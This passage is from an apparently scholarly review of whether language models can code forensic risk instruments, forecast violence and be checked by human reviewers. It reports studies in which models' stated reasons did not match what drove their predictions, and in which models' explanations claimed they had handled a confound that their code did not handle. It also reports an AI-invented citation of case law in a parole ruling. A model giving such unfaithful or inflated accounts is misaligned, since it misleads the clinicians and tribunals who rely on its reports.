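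*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) gives the clearest warning that language models can agree with one another even when agreement across models and clinicians is low. Two clinicians and three models rated 330 short artificial case descriptions, and median agreement among the models was above 0.93 in every condition. When the descriptions came from a full psychological formulation, all five raters agreed quite well about the person's sense of threat (0.72). When the descriptions were generated with minimal guidance, agreement among the five on that item fell to 0.10, although the models still agreed almost perfectly with one another.

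Developers train language models on similar text, so the models may well share the same mistakes. If three models mark "poor insight" present, a service should not count this as three independent opinions. For the same reason, the TRAP-18 prototype's strong agreement across workflows with several models is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Small changes in the instructions

The choice of model and wording can affect a depression rating more than the patient does. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring methods to make 880 artificial "raters". Each assessed the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared their scores with the participants' answers to a depression questionnaire.

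The choice of model explained 30.0 per cent of the variation in scores, and stable differences between participants explained only 10.5 per cent. In the PCL-R example, where the ICC was 0.80, differences between the people assessed explained 80 per cent of the variation.

Two randomly chosen raters with respectable AUCs (at least 0.70) reached opposite decisions on 40 per cent of participants on average, mainly because some raters scored everyone higher than others did. For example, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had nearly the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80), but Qwen would flag 24 in every 100 people as depressed, while Mistral would flag 80.

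Some of the changes that caused this were trivial. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points. An instruction to count only symptoms the person had explicitly reported lowered the share by 27 points. Acklin and colleagues' instruction to mark unclear factors absent is a similar choice.

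These results probably overstate the problem for a forensic service that uses one large model with fixed instructions. Many of Lin's raters were small models or used odd answer formats, and a participant's own questionnaire is not equivalent to an expert's rating. But larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, even though they ranked people better.

Irrelevant facts can also affect scores. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) created 50 artificial patients and asked four models for each one's risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. They then added up to 50 details of little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour, recycling habits and a liking for chocolate. They also varied the framing of the request, for instance by calling for strict causal logic or emphasising the human consequences.

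According to the paper's summary, the added details changed the scores significantly for all models and framings, but the detailed results are more mixed. GPT-4o mini became less stable under every framing. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not become less stable under most of them, although the logical framing shifted its scores considerably. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the four, the effect was clear under the neutral framing. The paper also counts a result for Claude under the clinical framing as significant, although its p-value of 0.012 does not meet the paper's corrected threshold of about 0.004.

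A statistically significant shift may also be too small to change any decision. The test is still useful for forensic software, because most of the details in a 900-page file have nothing to do with violence.

### Facts and inferences

Hudon's test allows AI only where someone can check the output against the documents. The evidence fits only loosely with the expectation, based on this test, that models will code recorded facts well and inferences about the mind less well.

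In the TRAP-18 study, all five repeat runs gave the same coding for leakage and the direct threat, which are things the man said or wrote. They varied on fixation, identification and last resort, which require a judgement about his state of mind. They also varied on "history of criminal violence", even though that item appears factual. Acklin and colleagues think its definition needs to be more specific. Someone has to decide, for example, whether an arrest without a conviction or an unreported fight counts before a model can code the item consistently.

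Human raters have similar trouble. In Dåderman and Hellström's study, the PCL-R items for personality and emotion had a combined ICC of 0.82, not far below the 0.88 for lifestyle and antisocial behaviour. The two least reliable items were "many short-term marital relationships" (0.38) and "revocation of conditional release" (0.43), although both should be on record. Few patients may have had several marriages or a revoked release, and an ICC tends to be low when nearly everyone has the same score. Rarity may also explain part of the low agreement on erotomanic ideas in the psychosis study.

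Current models seem to do well when the evidence is explicit and the definition is precise. They do worse when they have to judge whether something is normal in the circumstances, or when a person only hints at it. In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet assess accounts based on 180 people's own experiences. Both models assessed suicidality less well than partner violence or substance misuse. The models are old, and the benchmark was each person's own rating of the danger, but the result is consistent with this pattern.

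None of these studies had a model code remorse or insight in a forensic file, so any claim about those items is an extrapolation. Part of the difficulty would come from the file itself. If the ward notes record that the man who stabbed his neighbour said he was sorry, a model can find that sentence, but neither the model nor a psychologist who has only read the notes can tell whether he meant it. Larsen reports having seen quick PCL-R assessments based on records alone, and a language model working from the same records would have the same weakness.

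Similarly, Zhu and colleagues note that signs of affect (the emotion a person shows), such as flat expression and slow answers, are easier to notice in the room than in a transcript. Models that process sound and video might eventually help, but a service would have to validate them separately, and recording the interview would raise further consent questions.

### How to validate a machine coder

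In *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, Pimentel and Meyer (2026) propose a procedure that could be adapted to forensic instruments. They demonstrate it on the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. One of the test's codes, morbid content, applies when someone describes damage or sadness, such as a butterfly with a broken wing.

In an initial development stage, the researchers chose 30 responses with the code and 30 without it, tried nine models, and revised the instructions after studying the errors. Equal numbers make weaknesses easier to see, because a model cannot do well by always answering "absent".

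They then froze the instructions and tested the chosen model, GPT-4.1 Mini, three times on 2,176 new responses from 84 patients, in which the code appeared at its natural frequency. Agreement with human assessors on single responses was 0.72 to 0.74. In earlier research, experienced coders reached 0.90 and students 0.81. But when the researchers added up each patient's codes, the model's totals agreed with the assessors' totals at 0.94 to 0.95, which is as high as the agreement between experts.

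The totals look better because errors on single responses partly cancel out. This helps tests that use totals, but SPJ does not add up the items, and one item can determine how a team manages a case. A service that uses the HCR-20 V3 or the TRAP-18 should therefore set a standard for each item. If its own clinicians agree at 0.80 on substance use and 0.55 on insight, it could require the software to agree with them at about the same levels.

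Estimating kappa precisely takes many more files than the published forensic studies have used. Suppose an item's true kappa is 0.70. If half of the people assessed have the risk factor, 100 double-coded files give a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. If only one person in ten has it, the margin is about 0.25, and the service would need some 300 files to bring it down to 0.14.

A model can agree with human coders and still be wrong if the humans often are, so Pimentel and Meyer also compared the codes with questionnaire scales of depression, anxiety and similar distress. Their model's totals correlated with these scales at 0.59 to 0.71, slightly higher than the human totals (0.54 to 0.65). For a forensic tool, the equivalent measure would be later violence. Acklin and colleagues regard such predictive research as the next stage for the TRAP-18.

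A service can also test whether a model's scores stay similar when the instructions change, which requires no human codes. Lin found that raters whose scores were more stable in this way tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.71). Internal consistency, meaning how well a rater's scores for different symptoms fit together, was unrelated to accuracy across raters. A model's scores can fit together and still be wrong if they all reflect the same mistaken impression of a person.

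Local data can correct some of the error. When Lin used 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's threshold, average accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent and disagreement between raters fell from 40 to 20 per cent. Changing the thresholds cannot resolve the remaining disagreement, which was about which people were depressed.

Safety filters may also block parts of a forensic file. In Pimentel and Meyer's study, the software provider's filter at first blocked several dozen Rorschach responses as inappropriate, and a few with extreme sexual or violent content never got through. A case file may contain pages of such material, and it is often the most important part, so the service has to confirm that the model processed every page.

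A validation result applies only to the system the service tested. When Lin ran a compressed version of one model with different software and kept all other conditions the same, a median of 21 per cent of its decisions changed. A hospital that has validated a coder should therefore test any update on the same files before accepting it.

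## Whether machines judge overall risk well

A language model could code every item as a trained rater would and still misjudge how dangerous a person is, because the overall judgement depends on how the facts combine. That judgement is also harder to test. Researchers have compared AI ratings with clinicians' ratings, parole decisions and people's behaviour after release. Only later behaviour can show whether a risk rating was right, and few studies of language models have used it.

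### Ten invented cases

Shai Farber's pilot study, *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, comes closest to ordinary forensic practice. Three clinical criminologists, each certified in the HCR-20 V3 and with at least eight years' experience, rated ten invented cases from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). Farber gave the same cases to the most advanced versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024.

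| | Criminologists | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk rating | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Ratings of 4 or 5 | 30% | 47% |
| Agreement within the group (ICC) | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mentions of earlier violence (average) | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Recommendations of intensive treatment (average) | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Recommendations of gradual integration (average) | 4.3 | 2.0 |

All three AI models had a higher mean (3.2 to 3.6) than any of the criminologists (2.7 to 2.9). In one case, a criminologist noted that the patient's impulse control had improved a good deal over the previous six months, whereas Claude inferred a high risk from his history of repeated violence.

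Farber writes that the models gave history almost twice as much weight as the criminologists did. But the study measured how often the assessors mentioned each historical factor, which is different from how much weight they gave it. A criminologist may mention a stabbing only once and still base the rating on it.

Farber also concludes that AI tends to overestimate risk, but his study cannot show this. The ten people are fictional, so nobody can check whether they reoffend. The criminologists may instead have underestimated the risk, and Farber himself suggests that optimism or too much attention to recent events could have led them to do so.

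Relying on history may be reasonable. In the review of 50 studies described in the first section, the HCR-20's ten historical items alone predicted violent reoffending about as well as the full instrument. But if a model rates the man who stabbed his neighbour mainly on the stabbing, six years of treatment will hardly change his rating, and the tribunal wants to know how much difference the treatment has made.

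The comparison is also uneven, because the criminologists were trained in the HCR-20 V3 and the models never received its manual. A language model with the manual's definitions might do better or worse.

Some of the published numbers cannot be right. According to the paper, 15 per cent of the criminologists' 30 ratings were 1, which would be 4.5 ratings. The percentages for the AI models would fit 130 ratings, not 30, and imply a mean of 3.28 instead of the reported 3.4. The confidence intervals for agreement (0.41 to 0.69 for the criminologists, 0.68 to 0.86 for the AI models) are also much too narrow for ten cases. A standard calculation gives roughly 0.2 to 0.85 and 0.5 to 0.95, so chance could explain why the AI models agreed more closely. The study is a good reason to check other AI ratings for inflation, but it does not reliably show how large that inflation is.

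### Other people's judgements as the benchmark

An Israeli pilot study, *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), found the opposite tendency. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini made recommendations in 150 cases of sexual, drug-related and violent offending. These matched the human decisions in 56 to 68 per cent of cases and showed what the paper calls a consistent "rehabilitative bias".

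The agreement is weaker than it looks. If the models and the human decision-makers each favoured release in half of the cases, they would agree half the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.12 to 0.36.

The two pilots do not strictly contradict each other, because a model could rate a prisoner as high risk and still recommend supervised release. But a service cannot assume that a language model will err on the side of caution. Vowels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT rated suicide risk as less severe than health professionals did.

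A parole decision is also a poor standard of accuracy, because a model that matched every decision would repeat the board's mistakes. A model that disagreed with the board in a third of cases might be correcting those mistakes, but the study has no data on reoffending that could show whether the disagreements were corrections or errors.

*Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment* used experts' findings as its benchmark, though for a different question: whether defendants had been criminally responsible at the time of the offence. It examined 253 reports from Niuvanniemi Hospital in Finland. A small language model converted each section of a report into numbers, and a classifier learned to predict the examiners' finding from those numbers.

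| Section of the report | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conclusions | 0.99 |
| Psychiatric assessment | 0.90 |
| Psychological assessment | 0.88 |
| Previous records, such as hospital notes | 0.83 |
| Nurses' observations on the ward | 0.79 |
| Criminal records | 0.56 |
| Legal documents | 0.56 |

The 0.99 is unsurprising, since the conclusions contain the examiners' reasoning about the finding. A combination of the other sections reached 0.94. That result does not show that software could carry out the examination, because clinicians wrote the most informative sections during a stay of about two months and may already have formed a view by then. The classifier did little better than guessing when it had only the criminal records or only the legal documents. A language model given only the court file would probably have had the same difficulty, however well it reasoned.

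Vowels and colleagues compared the models with a third benchmark, people's own ratings of the danger they had been in, and found substantial agreement. The study covered partner violence that participants had experienced, so the result provides little evidence about forecasting who will commit it.

In a second part of the study, participants judged the models' answers. Most found them accurate, empathic and clinically useful. Their opinions did not differ between suicidality, partner violence and substance misuse, even though the models had performed worse on suicidality.

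### Predictions checked against arrests

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo to predict from short descriptions whether each of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. The data included whether each defendant had in fact reoffended, along with a COMPAS score. Volunteers in the 2018 Dartmouth experiment had judged the same defendants.

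Records showed a new arrest for 47.6 per cent of the defendants. All three models predicted reoffending more often than that, while the volunteers and COMPAS came close to the true rate. The models overpredicted most for Hispanic defendants. On average, they were less accurate than COMPAS by under two percentage points and no more accurate than the volunteers.

The models in this study predicted more reoffending than occurred, which Farber's study could not establish for its own models. The cause is unclear because the models were answering a yes-or-no question. A model may have overestimated each defendant's risk, or it may have estimated the risk correctly and answered "yes" for anyone above 35 per cent. In the first case the estimates need correcting, and in the second the user needs to specify a different cut-off.

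The models' answers also depended on things that should not have mattered. Accuracy improved when the researchers added a photograph of a stranger to the description, and they think the presence of any image changed the answers. Telling the models not to discriminate could cause what the researchers call a "catastrophic" fall in the number of people predicted to reoffend. Adding COMPAS scores or the volunteers' judgements made the models more accurate, in some cases more accurate than people. This suggests that the models may work better as a supplement to an existing tool than alone.

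These models are now old, and the best evidence that newer ones can forecast reoffending comes from Laqueur and Copus. They gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked for the risk of rearrest. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the benchmark, a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables each, even though GPT-5 had no training on arrest outcomes for this task.

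This is the strongest result in favour of the second view, but 113 hearings are very few for measuring accuracy. If police rearrested 30 of the 113 people, for example, an AUC of 0.70 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.82. The difference in accuracy between the two forecasts would be somewhat more certain because both concern the same people, but a modest lead could still be due to chance.

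Testing seven models makes it more likely that the best score is partly luck. Under the same assumptions, if all seven were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.08 above its true AUC on average. The real exaggeration should be smaller, because all seven read the same transcripts and probably made some of the same errors. A test of GPT-5 alone on a few hundred new hearings would show how much its score was exaggerated.

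The two forecasts also used different information. The statistical model had administrative data, while GPT-5 had the transcript of a conversation in which a prisoner explained himself. GPT-5 may have weighed the evidence better, or it may only have had better evidence. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* found no gain when a language model had only structured facts, which suggests that the transcripts made the difference. If so, it might be just as useful to have a language model turn the transcript into a few coded facts, which a statistical model could then weigh with its 91 variables.

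### Models fitted to local data

A service with its own outcome data could train a model on them. Brown and colleagues found that such a model had an AUC of 0.847 on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, compared with 0.629 for GPT-4 and 0.537 for GPT-3.5. The AUCs on a second set of hospital records were 0.894, 0.602 and 0.517, respectively.

They also checked the probabilities themselves with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

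Brier score = (1/N) Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave everyone a 50 per cent risk would score 0.25 without reading any records. At Vanderbilt, GPT-4 scored 0.251 and the local model 0.134. A fluent answer that includes a percentage can clearly be worth very little, although both GPT models are old and Brown and colleagues note that language models are improving with each release.

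Training a model on violence data is not enough to make it trustworthy. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of 40 machine-learning models. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only eight studies reported on calibration and only three tested a model on a different group of people. The reviewers rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias.

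Small samples are a common fault. The reviewers recommend more than 20 cases of violence for every variable in a complex model, but half of the models had fewer than ten. A model with too few cases learns coincidences in its sample. If the only three patients from one village all reoffended, it may treat coming from that village as a risk factor. In six studies, some of the predictors may also have been part of the outcome being predicted.

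*Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* refers to a "glass ceiling" in this field, which keeps even the best tools at an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.79. A hospital should therefore be suspicious of an AUC near 0.99.

A service also cannot rely on a language model's success elsewhere. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that language models' performance varied widely across 316 prediction tasks for which they had no examples to learn from. Mallari and colleagues report that *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found that language models' risk scores were not calibrated. A hospital would therefore have to check the scores against outcomes for its own patients.

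### Outcomes that earlier decisions changed

Accurate forecasts of recorded outcomes may still be forecasts of the wrong thing. The example of John in the third view showed that intervention can prevent the violence a forecast predicted. Statisticians can partly correct for this, provided they decide exactly what they want to predict.

Suppose 100 past patients had identical recorded facts. Sixty went into supervised housing and 6 of them reoffended, while 40 went home unsupervised and 12 of them reoffended. A model trained on all 100 will give the next such patient a risk of 18 per cent. If the tribunal wants to know the risk without supervision, the better estimate is 30 per cent, the rate among the 40 who had none.

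Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write this as

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Y(0) is the outcome a person would have without the intervention, X stands for the recorded facts, and T = 0 marks people who did not receive the intervention. The equation holds only if the recorded facts include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, a condition that is hard to meet in a secure hospital. If staff chose the 60 patients for supervised housing because of something worrying in their manner that nobody recorded, more than 30 per cent of those patients would have reoffended without the housing.

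The same problem affects the parole study. Someone who stays in prison cannot be rearrested in the community, so the 113 outcomes must come from people who were out of prison. These outcomes show little about how GPT-5 would rate prisoners whom a board considers too dangerous to release.

A hospital might also ask a language model to write the code for a local risk tool. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on such tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without guidance, none of the six earlier models dealt with the problem in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models dealt with it in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses and 2 per cent of healthcare responses. When the instructions specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the models wrote suitable code 99 to 100 per cent of the time. The newer models nearly always wrote suitable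 code even when the instructions only described the intervention and how people would use the predictions.

In 57 per cent of the newer models' unguided child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not adequately deal with this. Someone who read only the explanation might have assumed that the code had.

### Whether the stated reasons explain the rating

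Laqueur and Copus found a similar gap in forecasting, where GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions. Suppose it rates a prisoner's risk of rearrest as low and cites his job offer. A reviewer can confirm that the offer exists, but the prediction may have depended on the prisoner's age or on how he spoke to the board, and it might have been the same without the offer.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models' explanations are faithful. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how it made that prediction. Asking for reasons can also change the prediction, so a service that will ask for them in practice should also ask for them in its validation study.

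Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, and they tested this in four steps.

1. A model answers a question about one person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find a real case in the same data that differs in one or two facts.
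3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones, so they apparently contain some information about how the model decides.

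But most of the possible improvement was still missing, and between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations (7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2) were so misleading that all five observer models predicted wrongly. In one test, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the men.

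These results are compatible with those of Laqueur and Copus, because an explanation can be informative on average and still be unreliable for a particular prisoner. None of the tasks in Mayne and colleagues' study was forensic, and the observers were other language models, so a clinician might learn more or less from the same explanations.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes to the text that would alter their own decisions. But guiding the models with rationales brought their explanations closer to human reasoning while making them less faithful to the models' own decisions. A risk formulation in good clinical language may therefore be less informative about the rating than a clumsily worded one.

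A psychologist can directly check whether a fact the model cites affected its rating by deleting that fact from a copy of the file and running the case again. Suppose the model rates the man who stabbed his neighbour as high risk and cites his sister's death as the reason. If the rating stays the same without the death, the death probably was not decisive. The Finnish researchers did a similar check when they removed one sentence at a time from selected reports and reran the classifier. The check can mislead when a file repeats a fact, since deleting one of twelve references to drinking may change nothing even if drinking strongly affects the rating.

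The reasons an AI gives for its rating are best treated as arguments. A reviewer can check whether the sister really died, decide for herself whether the loss makes a relapse more likely, and adopt the argument if it is a good one. But she cannot use the model's record of accurate forecasts to support the argument, because it may have played no part in producing those forecasts.

### A cut-off is a value judgement

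Even a well-calibrated probability is not enough for a tribunal to decide whether to discharge someone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will commit a violent offence if they leave hospital. A tool flags 70 per cent of those 100 and correctly clears 70 per cent of the other 900.

| | Would be violent | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Cleared | 30 | 630 | 660 |
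| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four out of five flagged patients would have harmed nobody. Whether preventing 70 assaults justifies 270 needless detentions depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with an assault.

Let C_FP be the cost of a needless detention and C_FN the cost of a missed assault. For a patient whose probability of violence is p, discharge has an expected cost of p × C_FN and detention has one of (1 − p) × C_FP. Detention costs less when

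p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed assault counts four times as much as a needless detention, the cut-off for detention is a risk of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If the two errors count equally, it is 0.50. Data on reoffending cannot determine how much each error should count. A victim's family and a detained patient would probably choose very different weights, even if they agreed on every fact in the file.

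*The Contextual Imperative* argues that AUC and accuracy are insufficient in forensic work because they ignore these unequal costs. Abreu Filho (2026), in *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis*, makes the costs part of the evaluation through net benefit, a measure from medical statistics:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of correctly flagged people, FP the number of false alarms, N the total number of people and t the cut-off. Multiplying false alarms by t/(1 − t) puts them in the same unit as correct detections. The next table applies the formula to the 1,000 patients, where discharging everyone scores zero.

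| A missed assault counts as | Cut-off | Net benefit per 1,000: use the tool | Net benefit per 1,000: detain everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 needless detention | 0.50 | −200 | −800 |
| 4 needless detentions | 0.20 | 2.5 | −125 |
| 9 needless detentions | 0.10 | 40 | 0 |

The tool is equally accurate in all three rows. If a missed assault is considered as bad as nine needless detentions, the tool is well worth using. At four it is barely better than discharging everyone, and at one it does much more harm than good. A developer who reports only accuracy therefore leaves out information that a hospital needs before buying the tool.

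Abreu Filho also proposes scoring the evidence behind an AI output from 0 to 1, based on where each claim comes from, whether other sources support it, how the output handles contradictions and how much of the file it covers. This would help exclude ratings that rest on invented facts. However, his demonstrations are illustrative, and an AI system can still weigh well-documented facts badly when it produces a rating.

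The calculation assumes that detention prevents all violence and that the only alternative is discharge without support. A tribunal has other options, and each needs its own cut-off. If needless supervised housing is one-twentieth as bad as a missed assault, supervised housing is justified once the risk reaches about 5 per cent. The same 15 per cent risk could then justify supervised housing but not detention.

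Poor calibration changes the value judgement behind a detention threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose a language model doubles every risk, so that it reports 20 per cent for patients whose true risk is 10 per cent. A tribunal that detains people above a reported 20 per cent is then detaining people above a true 10 per cent. In effect, it treats a missed assault as nine times as bad as a needless detention, when it intended four times.

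If a psychologist asks a language model whether a patient is "high risk", the answer depends on a threshold that neither has specified. Sivak and colleagues note that low, medium and high bands can hide differences in risk and make calibration worse, and they favour individual probabilities. For example, two patients with risks of 21 and 60 per cent may both be "high risk", but a tribunal with a cut-off of 50 per cent would detain only the second.

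## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

Language models make mistakes in coding and in rating overall risk, and most proposals for using them in forensic work rely on a professional to catch them. Researchers have rarely watched forensic psychologists do this checking. The closest evidence comes from experiments with doctors, official figures on older risk tools, and court cases in which the checks failed.

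### Why fast coding invites trust

An AI can give a psychologist all 18 TRAP-18 codes within two minutes. She can then sign them after another ten minutes or spend the morning checking them against the case file. Her signature looks the same either way, so her manager cannot tell which review she did.

The model also gives a written reason for each code. When a human colleague guesses, the explanation often lacks detail, so reviewers learn to treat a detailed one as a sign of careful work. A language model writes an equally fluent paragraph whether the code is right or wrong, so a reviewer can infer almost nothing about the code's accuracy from the explanation's length and polish.

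Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it left out. Omissions are harder to guard against, because when the AI overlooks a threat and marks leakage absent, there is no cited passage for the reviewer to check.

Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who checks everything. For example, the AI may code poor insight as partly present when she would have coded it as present had she started from a blank form. The evidence supports either code, so she leaves the AI's in place. If she does this on several items, the assessment moves towards the AI's coding without her making an identifiable mistake.

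Reviewers may also check less carefully over time. Banks (2026), in *AI injustice*, reports that Felicity Bell, a legal academic at UNSW, calls this "verification drift". People become less rigorous under work pressure, and each useful answer makes it easier to assume that the next will be right. This is an expert's observation, not a measurement, but it is plausible because someone who has found no errors in thirty files has a fairly good reason to hurry through the next.

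### Experiments with wrong advice

Several researchers have tested reviewers by giving them advice known to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggested grade was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Experience gave some protection but not nearly enough, since even the most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

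*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with a language model. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the doctors given advice without errors.

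Both results somewhat exaggerate the harm if read as the effect of using AI, because they compare wrong advice with right advice and part of the gap comes from losing good advice. A comparison with unaided judgement is more informative, and Jabbour and colleagues made one in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 per cent without AI, rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

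On these figures, the help and harm would cancel out if about one in five pieces of advice came from the biased model (0.8 × 2.9 ≈ 0.2 × 11.3). A forensic service does not know whether its own software gives biased advice more or less often than that until it has measured the errors.

The same experiment tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, and in the biased version these were often medically irrelevant. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than without the explanation. A highlighted patch on an X-ray is harder to interpret than a quotation from a ward note, so forensic reviewers might do better. But the finding is evidence against assuming that reviewers will recognise a bad reason just because they are shown it.

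Recording each person's judgement before and after the advice shows its effect most directly. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt did this in their 2014 paper *Automation bias: Empirical results assessing influencing factors*. Twenty-six British general practitioners chose a prescription for each of 20 invented patients, saw a computer's advice, and could then change their choice. Accuracy rose from 50 to 58 per cent. The doctors switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1 per cent of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2 per cent.

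Prescriptions improved on average, but about one patient in twenty got a worse one because of the advice. The final accuracy alone would not have shown this. Neither Acklin and colleagues nor Farber recorded cases where advice changed a decision for the worse.

People do not always defer to an algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in their 2024 paper *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendations before deciding on bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice both lose the benefit of the tool, and a service could have both problems at once with different staff.

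### How often officials depart from a tool

Prisons in Catalonia use an algorithm called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk, including the risk of violent reoffending. Staff can change its rating, but AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021 that they did so in only 3.2 per cent of cases. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases.

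These figures may mean that staff are rubber-stamping RisCanvi's ratings. If the tool were wrong about 20 prisoners in every 100, staff who changed three of those 100 ratings could have corrected at most three of the errors. But staff would also change few ratings if the tool were usually right, or if they saw no evidence against it. More overrides would not necessarily help, because overrides usually make a score less accurate.

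A low override rate on a risk level is therefore weak evidence about whether staff would catch a coding error. A psychologist can look up whether a man made a threat, but an officer has no such way to check whether he will reoffend. A count of the known input errors that staff corrected would be more useful, but neither percentage provides it.

### Twenty items and one reviewer

Suppose a language model codes the 20 items of the HCR-20 V3 and is wrong on 5 per cent of them, with the errors independent of each other. The chance that a file contains at least one error is

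1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If a reviewer catches half of the errors, 2.5 per cent of the codes are still wrong, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.975²⁰ = 0.40

The reviewer would have to catch about nine errors in ten to bring it below 10 per cent. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult files, so fewer files would contain an error, but those files would contain more of them.

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on how she checks. Suppose half of the AI's errors are items wrongly marked present, each with a quotation she can open, and half are items wrongly marked absent because the AI missed something. Coding the file unaided would take her three hours. If she reads the AI's justifications, she spends 10 minutes and finds one error in ten. If she opens the quoted passages, she spends 40 minutes and finds nine in ten of the items wrongly marked present, but none of those wrongly marked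 absent. If she reads the whole file as well, she spends another two hours and finds nine in ten of both kinds.

| What the reviewer does | Total time, including 2 minutes for the AI | Time saved | Files with an error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the codes | 2 minutes | 178 minutes | 64% |
| Reads the justifications | 12 minutes | 168 minutes | 60% |
| Opens the quoted passages | 42 minutes | 138 minutes | 43% |
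| Opens the passages and reads the whole file | 162 minutes | 18 minutes | 10% |

These rates are invented, but full checking should cancel nearly all of the saving wherever reading takes up most of the coding time.

The table leaves out the psychologist's own errors. If she gets 5 per cent of items wrong when she works alone, 64 per cent of her unaided files contain an error, and opening the quoted passages would give a better result in less than a quarter of the time. This is the best argument for a light review, but it holds only if the model is as accurate as she is on real files, which the published forensic studies are too small to show.

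A better model might well make the reviewer less watchful, because at an error rate of 1 per cent she would see only about one error in every five files. If she then caught only one error in five, about 15 per cent of files would still contain an error after her review, compared with 18 per cent without it. The files would be much more accurate than before, but almost all of the improvement would come from the software, and a service would be wrong to describe her as its safeguard.

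### The Tasmanian Parole Board

Susan Neill-Fraser was convicted in 2010 of murdering her partner and was paroled in 2022, still maintaining her innocence. In December 2024 the Parole Board of Tasmania barred her from claiming in the media that she was innocent or wrongly convicted, and in May 2025 it widened the ban. The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser* reports that the document justifying the ban cited "fictitious" case law, probably invented by an AI system.

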